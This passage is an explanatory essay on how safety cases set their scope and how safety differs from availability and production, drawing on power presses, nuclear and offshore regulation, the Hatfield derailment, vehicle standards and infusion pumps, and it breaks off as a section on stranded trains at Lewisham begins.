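# How safety cases set their scope when safety competes with production and availability

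## What a safety case is, and how safety differs from availability and production

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The system may be a machine, a piece of software or a set of operating procedures. Operators of British nuclear plants, offshore platforms and railways write safety cases, as do suppliers of military equipment, and in recent years researchers have proposed them for AI. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) explains why the definition includes "acceptably" and the setting. Absolute safety is unattainable, so the writer has to show that the system is safe enough by some agreed measure of tolerable risk. The setting matters because almost anything, even Kelly's example of an ordinary house-brick, is dangerous if people use it badly enough.

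*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes safety cases for the most capable general-purpose AI models. It divides a safety case into four parts, which also fit the older industries. The objective is the standard that the system has to meet, and it can be a number. In the paper's sketch for an AI model, the risk is unacceptable if the yearly chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million or more. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the objective. The evidence is the test results, calculations and operating records that support that reasoning. The scope states the conditions under which the argument holds.

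Engineers write the argument as a hierarchy of claims. A claim is a statement that the writer sets out to show is true, such as "the fuel keeps its integrity in normal operation". Smaller claims support each large claim, and evidence directly supports the smallest ones. Under *Safety cases*, the guide that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) issued in June 2026, inspectors look for this trail from claims through arguments to evidence, though ONR leaves the layout and vocabulary to the writer.

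### A press with a guard

An industrial press stamps parts out of sheet metal, with a movable guard between the operator and the tools. An interlock connects the guard to the machine's controls, so the press cannot start until the guard is shut, and the guard stays locked until the tools have stopped. A safety case for this press, shortened to five lines, could read as follows.

1. Top claim: in normal production in this workshop, the press is acceptably safe for its trained operators, because nobody can touch the tools while they are moving.
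2. Sub-claim A: while the guard is shut, nobody can reach the tools.
3. Evidence for A: measurements of every gap in the guard, and the record of daily checks for bent or missing bars.
4. Sub-claim B: while the guard is open, the tools cannot move.
5. Evidence for B: an analysis of the ways in which the interlock can fail, and the record of daily trial strokes.

The first line states the objective and the scope ("normal production", "this workshop", "trained operators"). The argument joins the two sub-claims by reasoning that the guard is either shut or open, and a hand cannot touch moving tools in either position. This step looks obvious, but Kelly found when reviewing real safety cases that writers tend to neglect the argument. They supply hundreds of pages of failure analysis without explaining how it relates to the objective.

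Writing the argument down lets a reviewer see where it is weak. The evidence for A is fairly solid. *Procedures for daily inspection and testing of mechanical power presses*, a 2003 leaflet from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives distances to measure against. For example, a fixed guard with an opening of between 12 and 20 mm should stand at least 120 mm from the danger point. The evidence for B is weaker. A trial stroke at eight in the morning shows only that the interlock worked then, so for the rest of the shift the claim depends on the failure analysis.

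B also depends on nobody defeating the interlock, an assumption that none of the five lines mentions. In March 2024 an employee of a cable-drum manufacturer in South Kirkby was able to raise the guard of a printing machine, override the interlock and run the rollers while she cleaned them with a paper towel. The rollers drew in her fingers and partially severed two. The company was fined £24,395, according to HSE's *Manufacturer fined after employee's fingers severed* (2026). A scope of "normal production" might well leave out cleaning work like hers.

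Kelly's worked example is also a press, described in more detail. Its top claim is only that the control system's logic is free of faults, but even that needs two lines of argument and five sub-claims. The two lines of argument are that the logic meets all its safety requirements and that it contains none of the hazards the engineers identified in the software. One of the sub-claims is that, once the tools have passed the point of no return, the press can close unintentionally only if a component fails. A fault tree (a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to a given hazard) and a set of tests aimed at that hazard support this sub-claim.

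### Who writes it, and who judges it

The safety case belongs to the dutyholder, the organisation legally responsible for the risk, which is usually the operator. Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, the dutyholder for an oil or gas production platform is its operator, who may not start work until it has prepared a safety case, sent it to the authorities at least six months ahead (they may set a shorter period), and had it accepted. The authorities can later demand revisions, and if they do not accept those revisions they can suspend the safety case, in which case the platform has to stop. In the nuclear industry, ONR's inspectors assess the case, but ONR describes the dutyholder as its prime user as well as its owner. The idea is that the people who run the plant should need the document for their own purposes, even if no inspector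 reads it. For AI, Buhl and colleagues envisage a similar sequence, in which the developer writes the case, an internal or outside reviewer examines it, and a board of directors or a regulator decides.

*Introduction to Safety Cases* (Kelly, 2011) notes that developers know more about their products than regulators do, which is one reason to have the developer or operator prepare the safety case. The drawback is that the organisation arguing that the system is safe is generally the one that makes money by running it.

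A safety case requires the dutyholder to argue that the system is safe, whereas a checklist of prescribed measures relies on reasoning that someone else has already done. Power presses in Britain are covered by checklist rules. An appointed person must inspect and test each press within the first four hours of every working period and then sign a certificate. *The Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998* requires the certificate to state that every guard and protection device is in position and effective. The checks in HSE's leaflet include that taper pins are tight, that no split pins are missing, and that the slot in the guard's control disc is no more than about one and a half times as wide as the roller that drops into it. The inspector does not need to know the reason for that limit. Kelly describes prescriptive requirements as a safety argument that a third party has already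 made. Buhl and colleagues add that the reader of a safety case should presume the system unsafe until the argument convinces them.

Whether a prescriptive standard or a goal-setting rule works better depends a good deal on how settled the technology is. Sujan and Habli (2021) argue in *Safety cases for digital health innovations* that prescriptive standards condense past experience and work well for systems that engineers understand, but date quickly where designs change fast. A rule that sets only the goal leaves the dutyholder free to choose the means. The two approaches are also used together. Where a relevant standard exists, regulators still expect the dutyholder to follow it or explain why not, and in the press example the completed daily checklist is reused as evidence for both sub-claims.

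Safety cases spread after accidents. The British nuclear industry adopted them in 1965, following the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and the railways did so after the King's Cross escalator fire of 1987 and the Clapham rail crash of 1988. The destruction of the Piper Alpha oil platform on 6 July 1988, which killed 167 people, led to the offshore safety case regulations of 1992. In Kelly's reading of Piper Alpha and Clapham, the companies involved in such disasters had failed to demonstrate that they had thought about safety systematically, though they were not ignorant of it and had standards.

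It is much harder to say whether the practice has prevented accidents. For HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), researchers from Aberdeen University surveyed managers at 21 companies. Nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, while ten of the other twelve mainly credited the Piper Alpha inquiry's report. HSE estimated the industry's compliance costs up to the end of 1995 at £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion. Sujan and Habli find no conclusive evidence of better outcomes since then, partly because disasters on the scale of Piper Alpha are too rare for meaningful statistics.

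### Safety, reliability, availability and production

Four properties of the press are easy to confuse. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to the people the safety case covers. Reliability is the probability that the press performs its function without failure for a stated time, such as one shift. Availability is the share of time the press can perform its function. Production is the output the owner runs the press to make, in this case stamped parts.

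Engineers usually calculate availability from two averages:

availability = mean time between failures ÷ (mean time between failures + mean repair time)

The first average counts only running time. If the press runs for an average of 190 hours before it breaks down and takes an average of 10 hours to repair, its availability is 190 ÷ 200, or 95 per cent.

Reliability, the chance of running for a given time without a breakdown, is different from availability. A second press runs for an average of 19 hours between breakdowns and takes one hour to repair, so its availability is 19 ÷ 20, or 95 per cent, the same as the first press. If breakdowns come at a constant average rate, the chance of getting through an eight-hour shift without one is e^(−8/190), about 96 per cent, for the first press and e^(−8/19), about 66 per cent, for the second. Production is different again, since a press that is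 available all week makes nothing if no sheet metal arrives.

None of these calculations includes a term for harm. Suppose the interlock fails so that the press can run with the guard open. The press still stamps parts and the log records no downtime, so the production manager sees no failure. Availability may even rise slightly, because the operators no longer wait for the guard. This is a dangerous failure, a fault that leaves a protection system unable to act when needed, and it does not appear in the output figures. Engineers have confused safety with reliability often enough that *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson's book on system safety, begins its critique of traditional methods with a section called "Confusing Safety with Reliability".

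Safety differs most clearly from availability and production in extreme cases. A press that is kept switched off, with its power locked out, injures nobody but produces nothing. The lockout matters because a machine that is merely out of production can still injure the person repairing it. HRreview's *Lapsed inspection regime costs company £25,000* reports that a metal press with a faulty interlocking guard at a West Midlands factory started unexpectedly while a maintenance engineer was trying to repair it, and crushed a worker's head. Unlike a press with its power off, an aircraft whose engines have stopped in flight is not in a safe state.

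The other extreme is a press that never stops because someone has wired its interlock shut. It is available for every minute of the shift, and eventually it severs someone's hand.

The third press has a loose sensor on its guard. About a dozen times a shift, the sensor wrongly signals that the guard is open and the press stops. Each false shutdown lasts five minutes, so the press loses an hour of each eight-hour shift and its availability falls to 87.5 per cent. The press is safe, but it may well be unprofitable. The shutdowns also give everyone on the shop floor a reason to tape over the sensor, which would put the press in the same condition as the second one.

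The availability of protective equipment such as the interlock belongs in a safety case, whereas the availability of the press to make parts is a commercial matter. If the interlock is out of order for one hour in every thousand and nobody notices, an operator who opens the guard at a random moment has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being unprotected. ONR treats such figures as part of the safety argument. It lists unrealistic reliability or availability claims among the marks of a flawed fault analysis, and it wants dutyholders to study such data at their periodic reviews for signs that equipment is ageing.

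ONR confines its guide to nuclear safety and tells dutyholders to leave out of the safety case anything that has no bearing on safety, but the wish to keep running can still influence the argument. The dutyholder who writes the case also sells the output, and offshore production is unlawful until the authorities have accepted the case. British law also lets the dutyholder weigh the cost of a safety measure against the risk it removes, under the duty to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). ONR's guide reproduces Kelly's list of traps, the first of which is the "apologetic safety case", in which the writer explains away an awkward fault to avoid the expense of a redesign.

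## How the boundary of a safety argument is drawn

The scope of a safety case determines which dangers its argument must address. If the case for the press covers only "normal production", checking its evidence will not reveal that it leaves out cleaning, because none of the evidence is about cleaning.

A safety case defines its scope by specifying the system, its permitted uses and operating conditions, the kinds of harm considered, the people whose harm counts, and the period covered. ONR expects each nuclear safety case to define its scope, including the plant or activity it covers, any time limits and assumptions on which it depends, and its boundaries with neighbouring processes. The law or a technical standard usually settles the kinds of harm in advance.

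The table compares five frameworks. ONR's guide for nuclear sites and *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* are British. The other three are for road vehicles. ISO 26262, an international standard whose second edition dates from 2018, covers malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 (2022) covers functions that work as designed but not well enough. UL 4600, which the American standards body Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, sets out what a driverless vehicle's safety case must address.

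| Framework | System | Uses and conditions | Harm | People | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear sites | A site, a plant, part of a plant, or a modification | Every intended mode, including shutdown and maintenance, plus faults and accidents | Harm from radiation | Workers and the public, now and in future | Whole life of the plant, with a review about every ten years |
| Offshore installations | One installation, or several with permission | Operations within limits of weather and seabed | Major accidents, and serious pollution resulting from them | People on the installation or working in connection with it | Until dismantling, with a review at least every five years |
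| ISO 26262 | Electrical and electronic systems in production vehicles | Correct use and foreseeable misuse | Injury from a malfunction | People in the vehicle and near it | First concept to scrapping |
| ISO 21448 | Functions that depend on sensing the surroundings | Correct use and foreseeable misuse, including situations the designers did not anticipate | Injury from an inadequate function, with nothing broken | People in the vehicle and near it | Development and service on the road |
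| UL 4600 | The whole driverless vehicle and whatever supports it | The roads, speeds and weather the maker specifies, with no human supervising the driving | Injury from either cause, among others | Occupants, other road users and people who service the vehicle | Whole life, with updates from experience on the road |

### The system and its permitted uses

Drawing the boundary around a small system keeps the safety argument short, but it can leave out hazards that arise between systems. Two buildings on a nuclear site may draw cooling water from the same main, and the safety case for each may rely on that water without showing that it will arrive. ONR therefore wants clear interfaces between cases, evidence for any claim about outside services such as power and water, and a demonstration that the site as a whole is safe. A corroded brake pipe falls outside ISO 26262 because it is neither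 electrical nor electronic, whereas UL 4600 covers the whole vehicle.

Output first affects the boundary through the choice of permitted uses. A driverless taxi company has to specify its cars' operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and times of day in which they may drive themselves. If the company keeps its cars to dry streets, it need not show that they can carry passengers safely through heavy rain, but it earns no fares on wet days. A wider domain brings in more fares but adds hazards that the argument must cover. Even with the narrow domain, rain can start in the middle of a journey, so under UL 4600 the case also has to deal with a vehicle that ends up outside its domain.

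The offshore regulations limit how far a dutyholder can narrow the uses a safety case covers. The owner of a drilling rig, or of any other installation that does not itself produce oil or gas, has to identify the major hazards of every operation the installation can perform, not just those currently planned. If a production platform moves to a new location, its operator has to revise the safety case and have it accepted again.

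### Which harms count

In ONR's guidance, "safety" means nuclear safety, which includes protection from radiation and the safe management of radioactive waste. A scaffolder's fall in the reactor hall comes under other health and safety law. ONR expects the safety case to link to the separate cases for security, environmental protection, transport of radioactive material and ordinary workplace safety, but does not expect it to include them.

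A draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), which inspectors use to assess safety cases, allows them to consider non-nuclear risks as well when they judge whether a nuclear risk is as low as reasonably practicable. For example, extra shielding might save workers a small dose of radiation but require several weeks of construction work at height. An inspector who considered only the radiation would approve the shielding even if the construction work put the workers at greater risk overall.

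Offshore safety cases centre on the "major accident". A fire, explosion, loss of well control or release of a dangerous substance is a major accident if it causes, or has significant potential to cause, even one death or serious injury. Major damage to the structure with the same potential also counts. For most other events at work, the threshold is five people dead or seriously injured. A single worker's fatal fall down a stairway is therefore not a major accident, and the duty to identify and evaluate major accident hazards does not cover the stairway. The safety case must still show that the dutyholder's management system will ensure compliance with safety law generally, which includes managing the stairway but does not require a separate analysis of it.

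ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 divide harm by its cause. ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctions. For example, a memory fault might make a car's automatic emergency braking system, which detects obstacles with a camera and radar, brake hard when the road ahead is clear, and the car behind might run into it. ISO 26262 does not address how well a system performs when it is working normally. If every component meets its specification but the software does not recognise a person crouching to change a tyre, the resulting accident falls under ISO 21448. That standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver reading a newspaper because the car keeps itself in lane. Deliberate hacking falls under a third standard, ISO/SAE 21434.

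A carmaker could therefore comply with ISO 26262 and still sell a dangerous car. ISO published its first specification for the hazards it leaves out only in 2019, when automatic braking was already common. UL 4600 brings the different causes of harm together in one safety case, but it does not set a level of acceptable risk, so the carmaker has to state and defend its own.

### Whose harm, and over what period

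The offshore definition of a major accident covers people on the installation or working in connection with it, but not outsiders such as the crew of a passing fishing boat. The regulations address harm to outsiders mainly through pollution. Oil & Gas UK's *Environmental Component of the Safety Case* says the regulations primarily aim to protect the workforce, with a further aim of protecting the sea and coastal economies. The regulations also treat a normally unattended platform as if people were aboard, so an operator cannot dismiss the danger of a fire by arguing that the platform is usually empty.

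Nuclear safety cases cover a wider group of people. ONR's draft principles include future generations, which matters for waste that will outlast the company that made it. The draft sets the boundary of unacceptable risk at a yearly chance of death of 1 in 1,000 for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. A risk of 1 in 5,000 a year is therefore unacceptable for a member of the public but tolerable for a worker, provided the dutyholder has done everything reasonably practicable to reduce it. For accidents that kill 100 people or more, the draft adds a separate boundary of 1 in 100,000 a year for the whole site, because the risk to each individual can be small even when a single accident could kill many people.

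The choice of period can make a risk look smaller than it is. Suppose a repair exposes a neighbour for one week to a risk that would be 1 in 1,000 if it lasted all year, which is ten times the public limit. Spread over twelve months, the week adds only about 1 in 52,000, well below the limit. In its draft, ONR accepts that such periods are sometimes unavoidable, but it does not let the dutyholder rely solely on averaging or on the shortness of the exposure. It also warns inspectors to be cautious where a dutyholder keeps extending a "temporary" period because it has not finished the work that would bring the risk back to normal. Postponing such work often keeps a plant running, so production needs can influence how long a safety case treats a raised risk as temporary.

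### The argument for a safety-only case

None of the five frameworks requires a safety case to defend the system's output. They treat availability as a safety requirement where stopping is itself dangerous, but not as a goal in its own right. ONR's draft principles list "operational performance" among the matters to leave out, unless it affects safety outcomes. ONR consulted on the draft until September and plans to publish the final version by the end of 2026.

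Earlier guidance was somewhat looser. ONR's *The purpose, scope, and content of safety cases* (2022) let dutyholders write "holistic" cases that considered nuclear and non-nuclear safety risks together. In the June 2026 guide that replaced it, ONR still allows submissions that combine nuclear safety with other requirements, but tells inspectors to be mindful of the limits of their legal powers and professional knowledge. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) presents the new guide as a response to a government review that called for simpler safety cases, and ONR expects the guide to help deliver new nuclear capacity "more quickly and cost-effectively". The wish for more output therefore helped to produce a guide that excludes output from the safety argument, though ONR maintains that the standards it expects have not fundamentally changed.

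ONR's stated reasons are its powers, its inspectors' knowledge and the avoidance of needless complexity. A fuller argument for the boundary has four premises.

1. A regulator can judge only what the law empowers it to judge.
2. An independent reviewer can check one claim more reliably than a bundle of them.
3. When one argument serves several goals, benefits under one goal can hide risks under another.
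4. Production already has a strong advocate in the owner, so safety needs a document of its own.

ONR's legal powers limit what inspectors may judge. ONR may attach conditions to a site licence in the interests of safety, and an inspector who rejected a safety case because the plant generated too little electricity would be acting outside the law. But these limits do not obviously apply to what the dutyholder should write, especially since the dutyholder is the safety case's main user, as ONR (2026) repeats in its consultation on the draft principles. A manager deciding whether to postpone a repair needs to see both the risk and the lost generation. Governments can also extend a regulator's remit. For offshore oil and gas, HSE and the Secretary of State act jointly as the authority, and a single safety case covers both danger to workers and major pollution.

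Independent checking is easier when the reviewer needs fewer kinds of expertise. A specialist in reactor faults may not be able to judge electricity prices. But nuclear safety itself involves more than one claim. For periods of raised risk, ONR's draft guidance requires the dutyholder to consider the balance between workers and the public, and between the short term and the long term. Splitting the subject into separate cases also leaves some hard questions that no single case covers. A locked door keeps intruders away from nuclear material but slows down staff escaping from a fire. The security case and the safety case can each look sound even if nobody has checked the door against both. ONR lists a failure to address the requirements of the other cases among the symptoms of a poor safety case, which helps, although a nuclear safety inspector assesses the door only for safety.

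The danger of hiding risk is greatest when a case combines everything into one figure. Suppose a faster press cycle earns an extra £40,000 a year and raises the expected cost of injuries by £15,000. A case that reports only a net gain of £25,000 hides the injuries, which would stay visible if it listed the two figures separately. This is a good reason not to add the goals together, but a weaker objection to describing them side by side, as dependability cases do.

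That leaves the owner to argue for production. Few people would dispute this, but the owner is also responsible for writing the safety case, and its writers still have production in mind even if they leave it out of the text. ONR's list of symptoms includes cases where the writers add the argument that risks are as low as reasonably practicable only after the decisions have been taken, and cases where they argue difficulties away, reflecting a "good news culture". In such documents, production has already taken priority, and the reader sees only the safety claims that fit that outcome.

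The most serious objection, whichever premise one prefers, is that the owner has usually settled the plant's size, its stock of hazardous material and its line speed, the choices that matter most for output, before anyone writes the detailed safety argument. ONR's draft principles favour inherently safe design, which removes a hazard instead of controlling it, but only as far as is "consistent with the operational purposes of the facility". They encourage designers to cut the stock of harmful substances to the minimum needed for the plant's required function. In a commercial plant, that function is largely a production figure. A plant that has to process 1,000 tonnes of material a year will probably hold more of it than one that has to process 500, and the 1,000 tonnes is a fixed assumption in the safety case. The case therefore shows that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable for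 a plant of that size, but not how much safer a smaller plant would have been or who decided against it.

Regulators have tried to intervene earlier. ONR wants the safety case to develop alongside the design, starting with a preliminary version that identifies the main hazards. Under the offshore regulations, an owner who wants to convert a drilling rig into a production platform must notify the authorities early enough to change the design in response to their comments. These rules bring the safety argument closer in time to the decisions that create the hazard, but neither requires the owner to reconsider how much to produce.

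The four premises give good support for limiting a safety case's conclusion to safety, so that a regulator can accept or reject it without ruling on the business, but much less support for leaving out the production decisions that determined the size of the hazard. ONR's exception for matters relevant to safety outcomes seems wide enough for a willing dutyholder to record those decisions.

### Harm that moves elsewhere: the Hatfield derailment

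A boundary around one system can also miss harm that a safety measure shifts to another. Engineering X's *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield rail crash* recounts how a train travelling at 185 km/h derailed south of Hatfield, north of London, on 17 October 2000, killing four people. A cracked rail had broken under the train. Railtrack, which owned the track, had plans to replace that rail, but the work was still months away, according to *Remembering Hatfield* by RSSB, the rail industry's safety body.

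Railtrack feared similar cracks across the network and imposed emergency speed restrictions at nearly 2,000 sites. Railway 200's *Railtrack errors to the Network Rail era* judges this disproportionate to the risk and blames the company's poor knowledge of its track. The trade magazine Passenger Transport also cites politics, saying that after two earlier crashes the deputy prime minister had put Railtrack under extreme pressure to deliver a safe railway at any cost. Railtrack, as the track's owner, was a weak advocate for production in this decision, and nobody represented the passengers who needed the trains.

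Railway Gazette warned the following month that the restrictions were driving customers back to the roads, where more than twice as many people died on an average day as had died at Hatfield. A minister's figures in the parliamentary record, Hansard (2004), support the comparison, with 3,431 road deaths in 2001–02, or more than nine a day. On the railways 307 people died, but 275 were suicides or trespassers and only 15 were passengers or staff.

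These totals do not show how much danger a traveller takes on by switching to a car, since far more people travel by road than by rail. Evans and Addison (2009) calculated this for door-to-door journeys in *Interactions between rail and road safety in Great Britain*. Per kilometre, a car occupant was about ten times as likely to die as a rail passenger. However, rail travellers often walk to the station, and walking is far more dangerous per kilometre than travelling by car or train. Walking accounted for 65 per cent of a rail traveller's risk of death on the whole journey, and the railway for 21 per cent. Counting deaths among other people as well as travellers, Evans and Addison put the deaths at 82 per billion journeys by rail and 180 per billion by car, so moving an average journey from rail to car roughly doubled the deaths.

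There seems to be no published estimate of how many extra people died on the roads after Hatfield. On Evans and Addison's figures, moving journeys from rail to car causes 98 extra deaths per billion journeys, so about 41 million journeys would have had to move to cause four deaths, the toll of the derailment. That is roughly 4 per cent of a year's rail travel at the time. The extra risk is larger for long journeys, because the walk to the station is a smaller part of them. With the same death rates and the average distances for journeys to or from London, it is about 197 deaths per billion journeys, and 20 million diverted journeys would have been enough to cause four deaths.

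It is therefore plausible, but far from established, that the switch from train to car killed as many people as the derailment. Some passengers stayed at home, which is safer than either train or car, and others had no car to switch to. The benefit of the restrictions is just as uncertain. Railway Gazette noted that derailments caused by broken rails had killed only two people between the Hither Green accident of 1967, in which 49 died, and Hatfield. That record suggests the restrictions prevented few deaths. But engineers had just found the same type of cracking in rails of various ages, some in service for less than a year, so the record may have been a poor guide to the danger in late 2000.

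Evans and Addison studied rail safety measures that passengers pay for through higher fares, which move some journeys to the roads. They concluded that for most sensible measures the extra road risk is small compared with the intended benefit, but that for very expensive ones it can be of the same order. By their estimate, a fare rise of 0.5 per cent moves about 1.5 million journeys a year to the roads, and a rise of 5 per cent moves 15 million. At 98 deaths per billion journeys, that adds about 0.15 and 1.5 deaths a year respectively.

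Railtrack's safety case almost certainly could not have counted the road deaths, although no rule or ruling seems to address the point directly. British employers owe a duty to people outside their workforce, but it covers only the risks that the employer's own activities expose them to. If a motorist chooses to drive because the train is too slow and dies on the A1, the death was caused by road traffic. In terms of the five choices, that death falls outside the system (track and trains), the harms (railway accidents) and the people counted (passengers, staff and others on or near the railway).

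Railway regulation does recognise risk displaced from one part of the railway to another. *Strategy for regulation of health and safety risks*, an older document from Britain's rail regulator, ORR, supports closing level crossings and mentions the need to minimise any transfer of risk to other crossings. In a later text, ORR acknowledges the transfer of risk more generally but adds that others are best placed to judge it.

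One reason not to leave that judgement to the operator is that a track owner could use road deaths to argue against slowing its trains over cracked rails, and would profit from winning the argument. But if the operator may not count displaced deaths, some other body has to. In the 2004 exchange in Parliament, the minister put the cost of saving a life at about £10 million on the railways and £100,000 on the roads, a difference that no railway safety case would show. Patel, in a thesis on passengers who switch to safer modes of transport, argues that policymakers have overlooked cheap safety gains of this kind. In a report, the transport research company TRL proposes that the Department for Transport, which is responsible for both roads and railways, set up a review function covering all modes.

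## When stopping is safe and when it is dangerous

Availability counts as a safety requirement only where stopping is itself dangerous, so engineers first look for a safe state. This is a condition that the system can enter after a fault and in which it no longer poses an unacceptable risk. The workshop press is in a safe state as soon as it is locked out, and it can stay locked out for years.

Some systems reach a safe state slowly, cannot hold it for long, or have none that suits every situation. Availability belongs in the safety case if, and only if, losing the function causes a harm that the case covers.

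The dutyholder has to ask of each function separately whether stopping it is safe. A nuclear power station generates electricity and cools its fuel. If it stops generating, nobody receives a dose of radiation, but fuel without cooling can melt and release radioactive material. The nuclear safety case therefore covers the availability of the cooling pumps, but generally not that of the turbine.

Whether stopping is safe also depends on the scope of the safety case. The sudden shutdown of a large nuclear power station can contribute to a power cut, which can kill a patient who relies on a ventilator at home. The station's safety case leaves out that death because radiation would not have caused it. A hospital's safety case for its own electricity supply would have to count the death of a patient on a ventilator, because the supply is partly there to keep ventilators running.

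### What happens when different systems stop

| System | If the function stops | Safe state | Does availability belong in the safety case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | The tools stand still | Stopped, with the power off | Only that of the guard, interlock and brake |
| Reactor | The chain reaction ends, but the fuel still gives off heat | Shut down and cooled | Yes, for cooling |
| Aircraft in flight | It loses thrust or control | On the ground, after a landing | Yes |
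| Power steering | The steering suddenly becomes heavy | Parked | Yes, until the car has stopped |
| Infusion pump | The patient gets no drug | Depends on the drug and the patient | Yes, for many drugs |
| Passenger train | Little at first, then passengers may climb out | At a platform with the doors open | Yes, for getting people off |
| Driverless taxi | It may block the road | Parked clear of traffic | Yes, for getting out of the way |

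In a reactor, the heat that remains after shutdown comes from the radioactive decay of the products of fission. A standard approximation gives it as a share of full power:

P ÷ P₀ ≈ 0.062 × (t^−0.2 − (t + T)^−0.2)

Here t is the number of seconds since shutdown and T is the number of seconds the reactor ran before that. For a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat and has run for a year, the formula gives about 180 megawatts one second after shutdown, 30 megawatts after an hour and 13 megawatts after a day. Thirteen megawatts is still enough to boil away about 18 tonnes of cold water an hour. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in March 2011, the running reactors shut down when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then disabled nearly all the emergency generators meant to power the cooling, and three cores melted.

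An aircraft in flight has no safe state until it lands, so airliner certification rules make continued operation a safety requirement. A failure that would prevent safe flight and landing, such as the loss of all flight controls, must have a probability on the order of one in a billion or less per flight hour, and no single fault may cause it. The rules also cover partial failures. A twin-engine airliner can fly on one engine, but regulators limit how far its route may go from a suitable airport, because the remaining engine has to last until landing.

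### Fail-safe and fail-operational design

A fail-safe design moves to its safe state when something breaks, without anyone having to act. On many power presses, compressed air holds the brake off against a spring. If the air supply fails, the spring applies the brake and the tools stop.

Railway signalling works on the same principle. In a common arrangement, a small current runs along the rails and energises a relay, and the signal can show green only while the relay is energised. A train's wheels divert the current, so the relay drops and the signal turns red. A broken wire or a flat battery also makes the relay drop, turning the signal red even if the line is clear. Such faults delay trains but do not cause rear-end collisions.

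A fail-operational design keeps a function running after a fault. It needs spare equipment and a way to identify the faulty part. Two computers that compare results can detect a disagreement but usually cannot identify which one is wrong, so both have to shut down. With three computers, the two that agree can outvote the third and keep running.

Spare equipment costs money and adds weight, and it helps only to the extent that faults are independent. Three computers running the same software can make the same mistake at the same moment, just as one tsunami disabled many generators at Fukushima. A claim that a system can survive a fault therefore needs evidence about shared causes of failure as well as the failure rate of each part.

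A single plant can use both fail-safe and fail-operational designs. In most pressurised water reactors, the control rods are fail-safe because electromagnets hold them above the core, and if the power fails they drop in under their own weight. The cooling is fail-operational, with several pumps and more than one source of electricity.

### Power steering and ISO 26262

In electric power steering, the safe response to one fault can create another hazard. A faulty motor might turn the wheels when the driver has not asked it to. The simplest protection is to cut power to the motor, which leaves the driver to steer by muscle alone. This is a nuisance on a straight road, but halfway round a bend in a heavy van, the sudden loss of assistance may put the vehicle in the wrong lane. In a car with no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels, cutting the power would leave the driver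 unable to steer.

The first edition of ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctioning vehicle electronics, dealt mainly with systems that could protect people by switching themselves off. The 2018 edition adds guidance on "safety-related availability", for functions whose loss can lead to harm. Engineers list loss of the function as a malfunction in their hazard analysis and rate it like any other, by how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and how well the driver could control the car. If the hazard is serious enough, it gets an integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest. The engineers then write a requirement that the function remain available, and they have to meet it with the rigour of that level.

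Designers can keep a function available by making its parts unlikely to fail, or by adding redundancy so that the function survives a failure, perhaps at reduced strength. After the first fault, the car may then keep operating for a limited time until it reaches a safe state. The standard calls this emergency operation.

The time limit matters because a second failure becomes more likely the longer the car is driven. Suppose the steering has two independent motors, each of which fails on average once in 100,000 hours. After one fails, the chance that the other fails within 15 minutes is about 1 in 400,000. If the driver ignores the warning light and drives for another 100 hours, the chance rises to about 1 in 1,000.

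The safety argument for the two motors therefore depends on someone stopping the car after one motor fails. Letting the car run for weeks on the other motor is more convenient for customers but exposes them to more risk, while immobilising it after 15 minutes may leave a family on the hard shoulder of a motorway at night. ISO 26262 requires the maker to justify by the risk how long the car can run on one motor, so the danger of stopping in a bad place ought to count as well as the danger of driving on.

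### Essential performance and the infusion pump

IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for medical electrical equipment, contains nearly the same test. It distinguishes between basic safety, which is freedom from unacceptable physical dangers such as electric shocks and burns, and "essential performance". A clinical function is essential performance if its loss, or its decline beyond limits the manufacturer sets, would create an unacceptable risk. The manufacturer lists the device's clinical functions, sets a limit for each between full performance and total loss, and assesses what would happen to the patient beyond that limit. The essential functions must stay within their limits in normal use and when a single fault is present.

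An infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, is a hard case because it can do harm either by running too fast or by stopping. If a pump delivering morphine runs too fast, the patient may stop breathing, so the pump should stop if it develops a fault. But stopping is dangerous when the drug is noradrenaline, which doctors use to hold up the blood pressure of patients in shock. The body removes half of it in about two minutes, so only about 3 per cent remains in the blood ten minutes after the pump stops, and the patient's blood pressure may have collapsed long before then.

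The same protective device can thus save one patient and endanger another. Pumps stop when they detect air in the tube, since a large bubble can block a blood vessel. For a patient on noradrenaline, stopping for a tiny bubble may well be more dangerous than the bubble. The pump needs information about the drug to respond correctly, which is one reason newer models let nurses select the drug from a list with preset limits.

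Neither "stop on any fault" nor "keep going after any fault" works as a general rule for an infusion pump. Makers usually require the pump either to deliver the drug within its limits or to raise an alarm so that a nurse can take over. The safety argument then depends partly on the nurse, so it may be considerably weaker on a busy ward where one nurse has many patients. The US Food and Drug Administration received about 56,000 reports of problems with infusion pumps between 2005 and 2009. Its 2014 guidance recommends that manufacturers submit a safety case for a new pump and consider hazards including the delivery of too little of a drug as well as too much.

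### The stranded trains at Lewisham

A train standing at a red signal is about as well protected from a collision as a train can be. That protection worked at Lewisham, in south-east London, on 2 March 2018, but passengers still ended up in danger.

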